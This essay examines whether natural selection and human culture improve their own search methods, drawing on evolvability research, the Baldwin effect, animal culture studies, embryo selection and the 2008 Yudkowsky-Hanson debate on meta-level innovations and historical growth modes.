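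In biology, for example, almost all mammals have seven neck vertebrae, however long the neck is, while the number varies widely among birds. In *Evolvability* (2025), Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues mention one proposed explanation, that mutations changing the number in mammals also cause harm elsewhere in the body. A gene that affects several traits is *pleiotropic*. Soybean breeders face a similar problem when they try to raise both the protein and oil content of the seeds, because genes that increase one tend to reduce the other.

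Wagner and Altenberg proposed that evolvability improves when the genotype-phenotype map is *modular*, meaning that a mutation mostly affects traits that serve the same function. Selection can then improve an eye without disturbing a leg. They suggested that new genes, or mutations that change the effects of other genes, could make the map more modular, but they thought too little was known at the time to judge how this happened.

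Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon showed one way natural selection could improve the variation it works on in *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs* (2005). They used a genetic algorithm to evolve simulated electronic circuits with four inputs. One goal was to detect whether the first two inputs differed and the last two differed. The other goal replaced "and" with "or". A perfect circuit for one goal gives the wrong answer for 8 of the 16 possible inputs under the other, but both goals need the same two comparisons.

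When the goal stayed the same, evolution usually produced circuits that worked but had no clear parts. When the goal switched every 20 generations, the circuits evolved separate parts for the two comparisons and a third part that combined their results. After a switch, a few changes to the third part were enough to meet the new goal. The changing goals had shaped which designs were within a few mutations, though the scoring did not reward modularity. Circuits did not become modular when the changing goals had no subproblems in common.

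*How Can Evolution Learn?* (Watson and Szathmáry, 2016) compares this process to learning. A learning system can do well on new examples if they resemble past ones. In models of gene regulation, selection can do something similar. If it repeatedly favours organisms in which two genes are active together, it also favours stronger connections between those genes, much as a brain strengthens connections between cells that fire together. Later mutations then tend to affect both genes at once, which helps if future environments still reward the combination.

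The comparison explains how evolvability could improve without foresight, and also suggests how the improvement could fail. A learning system that fits its past examples too closely does badly on new ones. Similarly, a population could evolve a map that suits its past environments but makes it harder to adapt to a new one.

Recent simulations support both routes to evolvability. In *Evolution Takes Multiple Paths to Evolvability When Facing Environmental Change* (2025), Bhaskar Kumawat, Luis Zaman and colleagues let self-copying computer programs evolve in changing environments. The populations could adapt faster by evolving higher mutation rates, or by evolving code in which a single mutation more often produced something useful in the next environment. Like Kashtan and Alon's circuits, these simulations show what selection can do under rules the researchers chose, but not how often selection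 does this in nature.

Laboratory evidence is better for single proteins than for whole bodies. The evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues evolved a yellow fluorescent protein for four rounds. In some populations they kept only the brightest fifth of the cells, and in others they kept any cell that glowed yellow. They then selected all the populations for green light. The populations that had been under strong selection for yellow evolved green faster and reached a brighter green.

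This was because several mutations helped the protein fold into its proper shape, which made it glow more brightly and made it more robust to further mutations. Robustness accounted for more than three-quarters of each mutation's benefit to later adaptation, so Wagner concludes that the rise in evolvability was more than a by-product of better glowing. That seems only partly right. Robustness may well have helped during the yellow phase, when the protein was already mutating. But the mutations spread before anyone selected for green, so their usefulness for green can't be why they spread.

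### The case that evolvability is a by-product

Paul Sniegowski and Helen Murphy raised this kind of objection in *Evolvability* (2006). A trait can make later adaptation easier without having evolved for that reason. Gene duplication, for example, has been enormously important in evolution, but the spare copies come from errors in copying and repairing DNA that would happen anyway.

Michael Lynch objects that selection may be too weak in many species to improve the genotype-phenotype map. Many animals and plants have long-term effective population sizes below 10,000, so genetic drift overwhelms selection on fitness effects much smaller than about 0.005 per cent, a limit called the drift barrier. The benefits of a slightly better map are indirect and often delayed, so they may well fall below that limit. Lynch therefore thinks that mutation and drift may account for most of the genome architecture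 of these species, including features that look well designed for evolving.

Evolvability can also change simply because a trait changes. Pélabon and colleagues describe an analysis of crosses between small and large animals, which predicts that a typical size trait would lose about half its evolvability as it moved from the small parent's value to the large parent's. This is because genes that increase size tend to weaken each other's effects. Selection for larger animals would then reduce evolvability even though it acted only on size.

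For these reasons, showing that a species is highly evolvable does little to explain why it is. Reviewers disagree even about Barnett's experiment. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* treats it as proof that evolvability is more than a by-product. Pélabon and colleagues, more cautiously, cite it as an example of how to test adaptive explanations against non-adaptive ones, and say that rigorous tests at the level of genomes, populations and species are still needed.

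Both the by-product explanation and the adaptive one apply to Barnett's bacteria, at different stages. The mutations that first raised the gene's slip rate spread because of their immediate effects, so the early rise was a by-product. But once lineages differed in how easily they could switch, those that switched more easily replaced the others. The sceptics' objection is stronger against claims about animals and plants, where generations are longer, populations are smaller and recombination separates a modifier from its effects.

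Selection between species might still matter there. Pélabon and colleagues discuss a study of the nightshade family, which includes potatoes and tomatoes. Some species in the family can fertilise themselves, and others need pollen from another plant. The self-fertilising species split into new species more often, but they died out so much more often that the number of species that need a partner grew faster overall. One possible reason is that breeding with another plant preserves more of the variation needed for adaptation, but Pélabon and colleagues list several difficulties with inferring evolvability from such patterns. For example, species that vary more may also have larger ranges, which would protect them from extinction even if the variation didn't help them adapt.

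The evidence on modularity is similarly mixed. In the tropical vine *Dalechampia scandens*, the coloured leaves around the flowers vary independently of the ordinary leaves from which they evolved. That seems useful, since the coloured leaves attract pollinators and protect the fruit. But experiments using selection to change the genetic links between traits have been inconclusive, and these links often remain fairly stable across related species. Pélabon and colleagues point out that this stability could mean either that selection can't easily change the map or that it has favoured the same combinations of traits throughout.

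### Which parts of the search does selection tune?

The evidence is strongest for mutation rates in microbes. Selection has repeatedly raised and lowered the rate across the whole genome, and in Barnett's experiment it raised the rate at a single site without changing it elsewhere. Selection can also adjust how often organisms mix their genes, as when parasites kept mating common in laboratory worms. There is good evidence from individual proteins and simulations that selection can shape the effects of mutations, but not yet from the body plans of animals or plants.

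All of these are changes to the settings or moves of the search. In these experiments, selection did not produce a new step in the cycle, such as a new system of inheritance or a first form of sex. It also did not produce a general tendency for mutations to be useful in environments unlike any the lineage had met. But a few years in the laboratory is a very short time to look for either, and DNA, sex and CRISPR show that major additions have occurred.

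## Did brains and culture break the pattern?

An animal can learn in an afternoon what natural selection would need many generations to find. Yet brains had little effect on the planet for hundreds of millions of years. In his June 2008 essay, Yudkowsky explains this by two conditions that brains failed to meet. One is *generality*, the ability to produce many kinds of design. The other is *accumulation*, where improvements outlast their makers so that later ones can build on them.

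Natural selection meets both conditions, since it has produced designs as different as cats, oaks and bacteria, and genes preserve its gains. A beaver builds dams and a bee builds hives, but neither could work out how to build the other's structure, and neither worked out its own from scratch. What a cat learns is lost when it dies.

### Do animals pass on what they learn?

Many animals copy one another, so some of what they learn does survive them. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque called Imo began washing the sand off sweet potatoes in a stream, and other macaques picked up the habit. Within a decade they were dipping the potatoes in seawater between bites, perhaps for the taste. By the 1980s some were digging pools out of sight of thieves. Chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stone hammers for over 4,000 years, according to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying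 social learning and culture*.

The same review describes an apparent case of accumulation in bighorn sheep. After hunters and settlers wiped out some populations, conservationists moved in sheep from elsewhere. The newcomers didn't migrate at first, but over decades their migrations grew longer and they got better at reaching fresh grass higher up the mountains as spring advanced.

Biologists disagree about whether such cases count as *cumulative culture*. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* lists four common criteria: interaction between individuals introduces new behaviour, others learn that behaviour socially, it improves performance, and the process repeats over generations. Few animal examples meet all four. Homing pigeons may, since pairs found shorter routes home when experimenters kept swapping in new partners, but a single pigeon could in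 theory have found the same route alone. Sceptics suspect that others merely prompt many animals to reinvent behaviour they could have developed alone.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, tried to rule this out with a puzzle box. A bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could push a red tab and reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 to 72 hours in total, and no bee opened one. Training a bee took about two days and worked only when the researchers temporarily put sugar under the blue tab as well. They then paired 15 untrained bees with trained ones for up to 13 hours. Five of the 15 learned to open the box without a reward for the first step.

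So bees can learn from others a behaviour that they seem unable to discover alone. But the researchers invented this behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that bees could build up such a behaviour over generations.

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, accept that animal cultures can accumulate changes and copy them accurately. They think human culture is unusual because it is open-ended: it can keep moving into new kinds of behaviour. If they are right, Yudkowsky's point about accumulation is too strong, but his point about generality is well supported. Seventy years of potato washing have led to better ways of washing and stealing potatoes, but not to new kinds of behaviour such as making fishing nets.

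### The Baldwin effect

Learning can also steer natural selection without anything learned getting into the genes. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this in 1896. If birds learn to open a new kind of nut, those that learn quickly eat more and leave more offspring, so genes that help with the task spread. If the nuts stay the same for long enough, birds may hatch already able to do what their ancestors had to learn. Biologists call this the *Baldwin effect*.

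Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated an extreme case. Each organism has 20 genes, which control 20 possible connections in its brain. Only one combination of connections is useful, and an organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none. With two options per gene, there are about a million combinations, and trying a wrong one provides no information about how close it was to the right one.

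Hinton and Nowlan gave each gene three possible versions. One sets its connection correctly, one sets it wrongly, and the third lets learning set it. An organism makes up to 1,000 guesses in its lifetime, setting all its learnable connections at random each time, and stops if it finds the right combination. Its fitness is 1 + 19 × (1,000 − guesses used) ÷ 1,000, which ranges from 20 if it is born with the right combination to 1 if it never finds it.

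At the start, each gene has a one in four chance of being right, a one in four chance of being wrong and an even chance of being learnable. Only about three organisms in a population of 1,000 then have no wrong genes. A typical one of these has 13 learnable genes, so each guess has a 1 in 8,192 chance and a lifetime of guessing succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. That is enough to give natural selection something to work with, as the formula shows:

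| Learnable genes (all others right) | Chance per guess | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 13 | 1 in 8,192 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 1 in 512 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 |
| 0 | No guess needed | 20 |

Without learning, every row but the last would have a fitness of 1. With learning, each extra correct gene raises fitness, so selection can approach the solution one gene at a time. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes a rerun in which the wrong versions had gone by about generation 20. About 55 per cent of the remaining genes were correct and 45 per cent, or 9 in 20, were learnable. *How to Shift Bias* gives an average fitness of about 11.6 after 50 generations, which matches the table's row for 9 learnable genes.

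The learnable genes didn't disappear, however. Hinton and Nowlan point out that an organism with only a few of them learns so quickly that replacing them brings little benefit. Going from five to none raises fitness by 3 per cent. The simulation also had no mutation, so once every organism had the learnable version of a gene, the right version could never return.

Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, objected that the original simulation showed only that selection favours learning. For a Baldwin effect, the learned behaviour has to become innate. They ran the simulation many times, each time until every organism had all 20 genes right or the population could no longer reach that state. The population reached the fully innate solution in about 17 per cent of runs, after about 2,000 generations on average. They estimated the chance without learning at about one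 in 10 million.

That gap depends on how the simulation starts. In *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) began with half the genes right, half wrong and none learnable. The population solved the problem within 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs, although Hinton and Nowlan had thought sex would keep breaking up the right combination. An organism with that combination gets about 20 matings for every one an ordinary organism gets, and each mating has about a 1 in 19 chance of producing a child with the combination intact. The organism therefore has slightly more than one such child on average, so the combination spreads once it appears. Santos and colleagues also saw no clear evidence at the time that the Baldwin effect had happened in nature.

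Even where the effect works, it does not change natural selection's own steps, settings or moves. Learning changes which genotypes have high fitness, turning a flat fitness landscape with a single spike into a hill. Cooperation can do the same. In Houghton's own simulation, organisms had no learnable genes but met in groups of four, and a group succeeded if, for every gene, at least one member had the right version. The average number of right genes rose quickly to 16 out of 20.

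Selection also does not adjust learning to suit the search. Fontanari and Santos found that the innate solution was most likely to take over when organisms could make about 250 guesses. When they let the number of guesses evolve, selection favoured organisms that could make far more guesses, because they did better as individuals. The same conflict between what helps the search and what helps the carrier now arises with modifier genes.

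Tim Tyler, a regular commenter on Yudkowsky's posts in 2008, thought that brains had intervened in evolution more directly. Animals use their brains to choose mates, so brains have helped to shape the next generation of brains for millions of years. Yudkowsky answered with an imaginary cavewoman, Jane. Her choice would change how evolution works only if she preferred Johnny because she foresaw that a currently useless mutation in his visual cortex would make later improvements possible. Real mate choice favours some existing traits more strongly, but it involves no such foresight. Yudkowsky seems right, although choosy females can change how fast a trait spreads.

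### The brain as a second protected level

Human culture meets both of Yudkowsky's conditions. People make ploughs, vaccines and symphonies, and language and writing preserve what they learn. Yudkowsky notes that a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design. The programmer relies on tools and training that took centuries to develop, but even several thousand years would be much faster than natural selection.

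Yet he thinks the old pattern survived one level up, with the brain as the protected interpreter. He thinks writing and science affect how people think, but only shallowly. Bayes's theorem, for example, is the rule for how far evidence should change your confidence in a belief. Its discoverer didn't begin to reason that way automatically, because he couldn't rewrite his own brain. No amount of training in clear thinking can turn a randomly chosen person into Einstein either.

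Yudkowsky also imagines telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment. He argues that they would achieve nothing, so most of the power of that advice must come from the human brain. The example shows that the brain is necessary, but not how much culture adds. People with modern brains lived for well over 100,000 years without anything like organised science, so the brain without the culture wouldn't produce much science either.

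### Why a forecaster would have missed it

In "Surprised by Brains", a chapter of his debate volume with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagines two observers who have watched all of evolution but have never seen intelligence. They argue about the first humans, and both make predictions that are far too cautious. The Skeptic supposes that brains might work 50 per cent faster than natural selection, in which case they would need billions of years to catch up. The Believer expects them to be a thousand times faster. His boldest guess is that, after a billion years, brains might be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade.

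The Skeptic makes several reasonable mistakes. He knows that finding out whether a mutation helps takes a huge number of real trials, so he can't see how a brain could skip them. The Believer answers that a brain can use abstraction to learn something about designs it hasn't tried from the few it has. The Skeptic also asks how brains could make anything without ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins. And since chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their genes with humans, he expects them to be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas.

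In a later chapter, Yudkowsky guesses that one improvement led to another in human ancestors. Getting better at understanding others might have led to better self-understanding, then to language, and then to politics, which rewarded cleverness even more. Natural selection could have done this without speeding up, as long as it reached designs that were each a small change away from a better one. He admits that the fossils don't show the order of events.

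The dialogue is a good warning against assuming that a new kind of optimiser will work at the old one's pace, but Yudkowsky wrote it with hindsight. Animals had brains for more than 500 million years before any of them wrote anything down, and the Skeptic would have been right for nearly all that time. A forecaster who predicted a revolution each time a larger brain evolved would have been repeatedly wrong.

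### Does culture change how people think?

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks culture shapes the mind much more deeply than Yudkowsky allows. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) she argues that people learn from others how to imitate, how to work out what someone else is thinking, and how to use language. She thinks genes contribute a friendlier temperament, closer attention to faces and voices, and a greater general capacity to learn. On this view, children learn some of their ways of learning, as well as their knowledge, from the people around them.

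She draws on a study of deaf people in Nicaragua, where a new sign language began to form in the late 1970s. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported that the first signers, by then adults, had few signs for thinking and knowing. They also did badly on simple tests of understanding that someone else could hold a false belief. When tested again two years later, they had learned more of these signs and did better. Other psychologists doubt that people learn this ability from their culture, because some experiments suggest that infants already have it. Attempts to repeat those experiments have had mixed results.

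Reading is a clearer case, because writing is only about 5,000 years old and until recently few people could read. In 1979 José Morais and colleagues asked Portuguese adults who had never learned to read to remove the first sound from a made-up word. They mostly failed, while adults from similar backgrounds who had learned to read late in life mostly succeeded. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned the brains of 63 adults, of whom 10 couldn't read and 22 had learned as adults. In better readers, written words produced a stronger response in one area of the left visual cortex. Reading also changed how the brain responded to speech.

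A commenter called Pearson raised a similar point with Yudkowsky in 2008, mentioning that blind people who read Braille devote more of their brain to their fingers. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant that the *learning algorithm* stays the same, not the connections between brain cells. The learning algorithm is the built-in procedure by which experience changes those connections. Pearson answered that nobody knows whether the brain has such a fixed procedure.

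Dehaene's result fits Yudkowsky's reply quite well, since people learn to read very different scripts with roughly the same part of the brain. Heyes's theory is harder to reconcile with that reply, because if imitation is learned, then culture has changed one of the procedures by which people learn. Yudkowsky could say that imitation still depends on a more basic learning procedure, and Heyes would agree. But then the protected part of human thinking is small, much as the logical principle of natural selection is a small part of how evolution works.

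Tyler objected that Yudkowsky had picked the wrong unit. People soak their brains in culture and then add machinery, he wrote, so they don't think with bare brains. Long multiplication of two ten-digit numbers takes 100 single-digit multiplications, and hardly anyone can keep track of the results in their head. Most adults can do it with the same brain once they have pencil, paper and a method from school.

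The right unit depends on what you want to explain. If you want to explain modern technology, the searcher is surely a person with notation, instruments and colleagues. Culture has changed the steps of that person's search many times, but nobody has redesigned the brain. Yudkowsky himself calls science a meta-level invention, so he and Tyler disagree mainly about how much such inventions matter.

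Schooling gives one rough measure. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education raised IQ by about 1 to 5 points. This makes "shallow" seem a poor description of what a dozen years of school can do, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because IQ tests measure performance rather than the learning algorithm.

Over longer periods, culture and genes change together. Most adult mammals can't digest the sugar in milk, but after people began keeping dairy animals, variants that let adults digest it spread through several populations. Yudkowsky regards recent changes of this kind as small adjustments, unlike the development of a complex new organ. He is probably right about the past 10,000 years, which at 25 years per generation is only 400 generations. A variant with a 1 per cent advantage needs about 2,000 generations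 to become universal in even a small population. But human ancestors made stone tools for some three million years, during which their brains roughly tripled in size. If better tools and teaching gave better learners an advantage, culture contributed to the evolution of the brain that Yudkowsky treats as fixed.

### Editing and selecting human genes

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that people hadn't started to genetically engineer themselves. Ten years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He used a tool that biologists had developed from CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, to try to protect the girls from HIV. A third child followed, and a Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison. In 2025 several start-ups, including Preventive, announced plans to develop heritable editing to prevent disease.

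Doctors can also edit the genes of patients. In late 2023 British and American regulators approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease that edits the stem cells that make blood. The patients' children don't inherit the change, because it never reaches the germline. Neither this treatment nor He's experiment was meant to improve anyone's thinking.

Such an attempt would be difficult because so many genes are involved. A 2022 study of about three million people found nearly 4,000 genetic variants associated with how long people stay in education. A typical one was associated with a week or two of extra schooling. Changing a few of them would make almost no difference, and changing hundreds safely is far beyond current methods.

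Embryo screening is closer to practical use. Parents who use IVF can have several embryos tested and choose the one with the highest genetic score, and American companies including Herasight and Nucleus offer scores for intelligence. The expected gain over an average embryo is

15 × √(*R*² ÷ 2) × *m*

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, *R*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts, and *m* is how far the best of the batch lies above the mean, in standard deviations. The division by two reflects the fact that siblings differ less than strangers do. If the score predicts 5 per cent of the variation, choosing from five embryos gains about 2.8 points and choosing from ten gains about 3.6.

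In 2019 Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated the gain at about 2.5 IQ points with the scores then available. Companies have since claimed six points or more. All these figures are predictions from the DNA of adults. No study has shown that children selected in this way are more intelligent.

Yudkowsky thought that a generation with an average IQ of 140 would transform society, but he pointed out that each round of improvement would take about 18 years because the children would have to grow up. At 3 points per round, raising the average from 100 to 140 would take about 13 rounds. With 25 years between generations, that is more than 300 years, even if every family took part and the gain never shrank.

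## Do the speed-ups in history come from changes at the meta level?

Human brains have changed little since farming began, yet people now invent things far faster than the first farmers did. Yudkowsky thinks a search can speed up like this even if the search method doesn't improve. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he compares it to jumping between islands. If good islands tend to lie near better ones, the jumper keeps reaching better islands without getting any better at jumping.

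For this reason Yudkowsky objected to plotting progress against time. He wanted to plot improvement against optimisation power, meaning the amount of searching that went into it. He was arguing with Hanson, who had extrapolated past economic growth and concluded that the world economy might one day double in weeks rather than years. Yudkowsky replied that this should depend on what the next great innovation was. He thought a series of drugs that each added five IQ points might cut the doubling time to about seven years, but he expected a very different figure for an AI system that could redesign itself. Hanson answered that his estimate didn't assume any particular innovation, and that he didn't think all innovations would have the same effect.

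### Acceleration with an unchanged searcher

Suppose a workshop always tests 100 ideas a year and never gets better at choosing them. It starts with 10 tools, and each tool adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance that a new idea will work. At first one idea in 1,000 works, so the next tool takes about ten years. With 100 tools the workshop adds about one a year, and with 1,000 tools about ten a year. The collection grows by 1 per cent a year and doubles roughly every 70 years.

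If new tools come from combining two old ones, the chance of success may rise with the square of the number of tools. Starting from the same one in 1,000, the collection then doubles to 20 in 50 years, to 40 in another 25, and to 80 in another 12 or 13. The formula gives an infinite number of tools after 100 years, but the workshop reaches its limit after about 97, when it has some 316 tools and every idea works. From then on it adds exactly 100 tools a year. An unchanged searcher can therefore accelerate for a long time, but only until every attempt succeeds.

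As long as the workshop tests 100 ideas a year, plotting its tools against time gives the same curve as plotting them against ideas tested. The curves differ when the rate of testing changes. Suppose that, in the first version, a second workshop opens and the two share their tools. The collection now grows by 2 per cent a year, so the curve against time steepens. The curve against ideas tested stays the same because each idea is as likely to work as before.

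Yudkowsky's graph can therefore show whether progress sped up only because there was more searching, but not why each attempt became more productive. The curve would steepen on both graphs if the workshop learned to pick ideas that were twice as likely to work. It would also do so if the workshop went on picking ideas in the same way but discovered something like electricity, which makes many new tools possible.

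### Hanson's test

Hanson replied on the same day, 23 June 2008, in "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism". He took Yudkowsky to be ranking innovations by how much they speed up growth. The biggest effect would come from a new dominant optimiser, such as natural selection or human brains with culture. Next would come changes to how such an optimiser works, such as cells, sex, writing and science. Object-level innovations that make others possible would come last.

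He first compared this ranking with five events that stand out in the fossil record. In the table, prokaryotes are simple cells such as bacteria, and eukaryotes have more complex cells with a nucleus. The last column gives Yudkowsky's view of each event, which he set out in "Life's Story Continues" in November.

| Event | Billion years ago | Yudkowsky's view |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 | Meta-level or not, as a matter of taste |
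| Prokaryotes in long chains | 3.5 | Unimportant |
| Single-celled eukaryotes | 1.8 | Unimportant |
| Sexual eukaryotes | 1.1 | The clearest meta-level change |
| Animals | 0.6 | Many new designs, but the same search |

Hanson counted perhaps two of the five as changes to how natural selection works, and none as a new optimiser. He added that the beginning of human culture is barely noticeable beside these events. He accepted that the fossil record is too poor for a close match, so he claimed only that it doesn't strongly support the ranking. The dates are also a problem, because fossils can show that sex had begun by a certain time but not when it started. Most biologists now think the common ancestor of all living eukaryotes was sexual, so sex may have arisen with the eukaryotes, which Yudkowsky considered unimportant.

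Hanson thought the evidence from human history was better. He argued that writing could hardly have caused farming, because few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Archaeology strengthens his case, since farming began at least 5,000 years before writing. Hanson thought it more plausible that people had slowly learned to manage plants and animals until they knew enough to live in one place.

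He also doubted that scientific thinking caused the industrial revolution, because such thinking had appeared in many times and places without being especially useful. He guessed that industry depended on networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

Hanson seems right about writing and farming, but his explanation of industry supports Yudkowsky's view more than he suggests. A chemist who can read other chemists' results can skip experiments that have already failed and combine discoveries from several laboratories, which changes how people search. Hanson rejected one meta-level cause of industry and proposed another, though he thought the size of the economy determined when that second cause could appear.

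### How much faster was each era?

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised until the end of 2000, had already tried to measure these speed-ups. He used 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, covering two million years. For most of that time they are really estimates of population, because nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. He then described history as a series of *growth modes*, each with its own fixed doubling time. These figures come from the version that he preferred in May 2000:

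| What grew | Doubling time | Speed-up over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | |
| World product, hunting | 224,000 years | About 150 times |
| World product, farming | 909 years | About 250 times |
| World product, industry | 6.3 years | About 140 times |

Each new mode begins as a small part of the economy and eventually outgrows the old one. Hanson combined the old part *x* and the new part *y* with the formula (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*). If *a* is 1, this adds them. If *a* is much larger, the total nearly equals whichever part is bigger, so the change from one mode to the next is sudden. If *a* is close to zero, the change is very slow. The best-fitting value of *a* was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson suggests that farming replaced hunting because both needed the same land, while farming and industry improved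 each other.

The industrial figure looks wrong so far. In this version of the model, industry becomes the larger part of the economy only around 2020, and growth should have been speeding up towards a doubling every six years. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that the world economy took 19 years to double after 2000. Hanson's simpler model, a sum of four exponentials, has doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, and the last is closer to what happened.

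Either way, farming and industry each brought a very large speed-up, and neither was obviously in a different class from the other. Hanson expected that if Yudkowsky's ranking were right, the arrival of humans would have been much more dramatic than either. The table's first two rows don't support that, but they compare the size of animal brains with the size of an economy, and Hanson warns that the two aren't directly comparable. The table doesn't measure how fast natural selection was producing new designs before humans, so the human speed-up could have been much larger or much smaller than 150 times by that standard.

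The modes also raise a problem of timing, because total growth can speed up long after the change that caused it. Suppose one region has 1 per cent of the world economy and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the rest grows by 0.1 per cent. World growth is then about 0.12 per cent. After about 245 years, the region makes up half of the world economy and world growth has risen to 1.05 per cent, although neither part has changed its own rate. The cause of the speed-up is the region's faster growth, which began at least two centuries before world growth took off.

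In the discussion under *[SEQ RERUN] Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, a reader argued that a change at the meta level, such as writing, affects how fast progress speeds up before it affects output, so its results take time to show. If writing had doubled growth from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent a year, output a century later would have been only about 10 per cent higher than without it, a difference archaeologists would struggle to detect. This delay makes Hanson's test less decisive and Yudkowsky's claim harder to check.

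### What should count as speed?

In November, Yudkowsky replied in "Observing Optimization" that he hadn't thought to derive predictions like Hanson's. He was interested in how fast designs improve, and the size of a population or an economy is a poor guide to that.

He gave the example of a new kind of wolf that hunts 20 per cent better but uses 10 per cent more energy. If the supply of prey is fixed, the new wolves replace the old ones, but land that fed 100 wolves now feeds about 91. Better weapons could likewise have left human populations smaller or unchanged.

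Complexity is no easier to use. In 1966 the biologist George Williams attacked the idea that evolution makes steady progress towards more advanced animals. He pointed to the liver fluke, a parasite that passes through a snail, a blade of grass and a sheep, and changes its body form several times. It's hard to say whether that makes it more or less advanced than a frog. Williams also noted that fishery biologists feared lampreys and other ancient kinds of fish because these fish competed so well with modern ones.

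Yudkowsky suggested measuring how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after the environment changes, or how much genetic information a species can maintain. He expected sex to have improved both, but he didn't know how its effects should appear in the fossil record. Faster evolution might produce more new species, or sex might produce fewer by continually mixing a population's genes.

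In "Life's Story Continues", published the same day, he divided optimisation velocity into three factors:

- *Slope* is how many better designs lie within reach, and how much better they are.
- *Resources* are what the search has to work with, such as the number of individuals in a population or the power of a computer.
- *Efficiency* is how much searching a given amount of resources buys, which depends on how the optimiser works.

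In the workshop example, electricity improves the slope, a second workshop adds resources, and a better way of choosing ideas raises efficiency. Only the last is clearly a meta-level change, and Yudkowsky thinks such changes are rare. He therefore expects most of the historical record to reflect slope. For example, nerve cells let the parts of a large body coordinate their movements, which made many new animals possible without changing natural selection. He sees little happening at the meta level between the first sexual animals and humans.

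This answers the ranking Hanson had attributed to Yudkowsky, because an object-level innovation can have a huge effect if it opens up enough new designs. But it also weakens Yudkowsky's claim in June that changes such as sex and science begin new epochs in which everything goes faster. Hanson had already asked him why anyone should expect a future meta-level change to cause a speed-up if past ones had no clear connection with speed-ups.

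### Farming and the three factors

Farming affected all three factors. The hundredfold rise in population that Yudkowsky mentioned was a large increase in resources. The slope probably rose too, because people with fields and herds could improve ploughs, irrigation and breeds of cattle. Efficiency may have fallen at first, if Yudkowsky was right to suspect that badly fed farmers thought slightly less well than hunter-gatherers. It could then have risen when spare food supported specialists and cities, where people later invented writing.

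How much population growth should have sped up invention depends on how many useful ideas the extra people added. If useful ideas increase in proportion to population, a hundred times as many people invent things a hundred times as fast. If the rate of invention instead rises with the logarithm of population, as the rate of adaptation roughly does in large asexual populations, going from 4 million people to 400 million raises it by only 30 per cent. Yudkowsky didn't say which rule applies to human inventors, and without one, his three factors fit almost any speed-up that historians might find.

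Climate may also have mattered. Farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, about 11,700 years ago. The earlier climate was colder and less stable, so people may have known enough to farm long before it was worth doing. In that case, farming began when it did because the climate changed, not because people developed a new way of thinking or reached a critical amount of knowledge.

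### How much confidence does a theory need data for?

Hanson replied that he hoped Yudkowsky could connect his abstractions to other data, if not to the historical record. Otherwise, Hanson couldn't see how anyone could have much confidence in them. Yudkowsky answered that you need a close fit to the data to predict the next doubling time, but not to predict that nobody will find fossil rabbits in rocks older than the first animals.

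He also pointed out that growth modes describe what happened without explaining it. You can't tell from a list of doubling times whether an innovation changed how people search. This is a fair criticism of the table, although Hanson did propose causes for farming and industry.

This dispute rested on a disagreement about which events belong in the same category. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson argued that no one description is deepest for every purpose. You need a hammer's weight and volume to work out how hard it is to carry, but its colour and texture to judge it as wall art. For growth, he preferred concepts from economics because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. Yudkowsky replied that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category nearly settles the argument in advance.

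Hanson has the better case on evidence, since historians could test his claims about farming and industry. But his category contains only two speed-ups measured in the same units, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. That is very few for predicting a third, especially if the third has a different cause.

Hanson and Yudkowsky partly agreed by the end. Hanson proposed that the "oomph" of an innovation depends on much more than whether it is meta. He allowed that meta-level innovations may be bigger than average, and said that it also helps to ask how much new search space an innovation opens up. Yudkowsky had just said much the same when he denied that non-meta innovations must have small effects. They still disagreed about how much bigger meta-level innovations tend to be, which neither had measured.

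### One curve or several eras?

Both men divided history into eras with different speeds. Later work on economic growth asks whether those eras exist at all. In a technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman fitted one equation to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019:

growth rate = *s* × *y*ᴮ + *δ* + random shocks

Here *y* is output, *s* reflects how much of it people reinvest and how well, and *δ* allows for steady losses. Growth is exponential if *B* is zero, and the growth rate rises with output if *B* is above zero. Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

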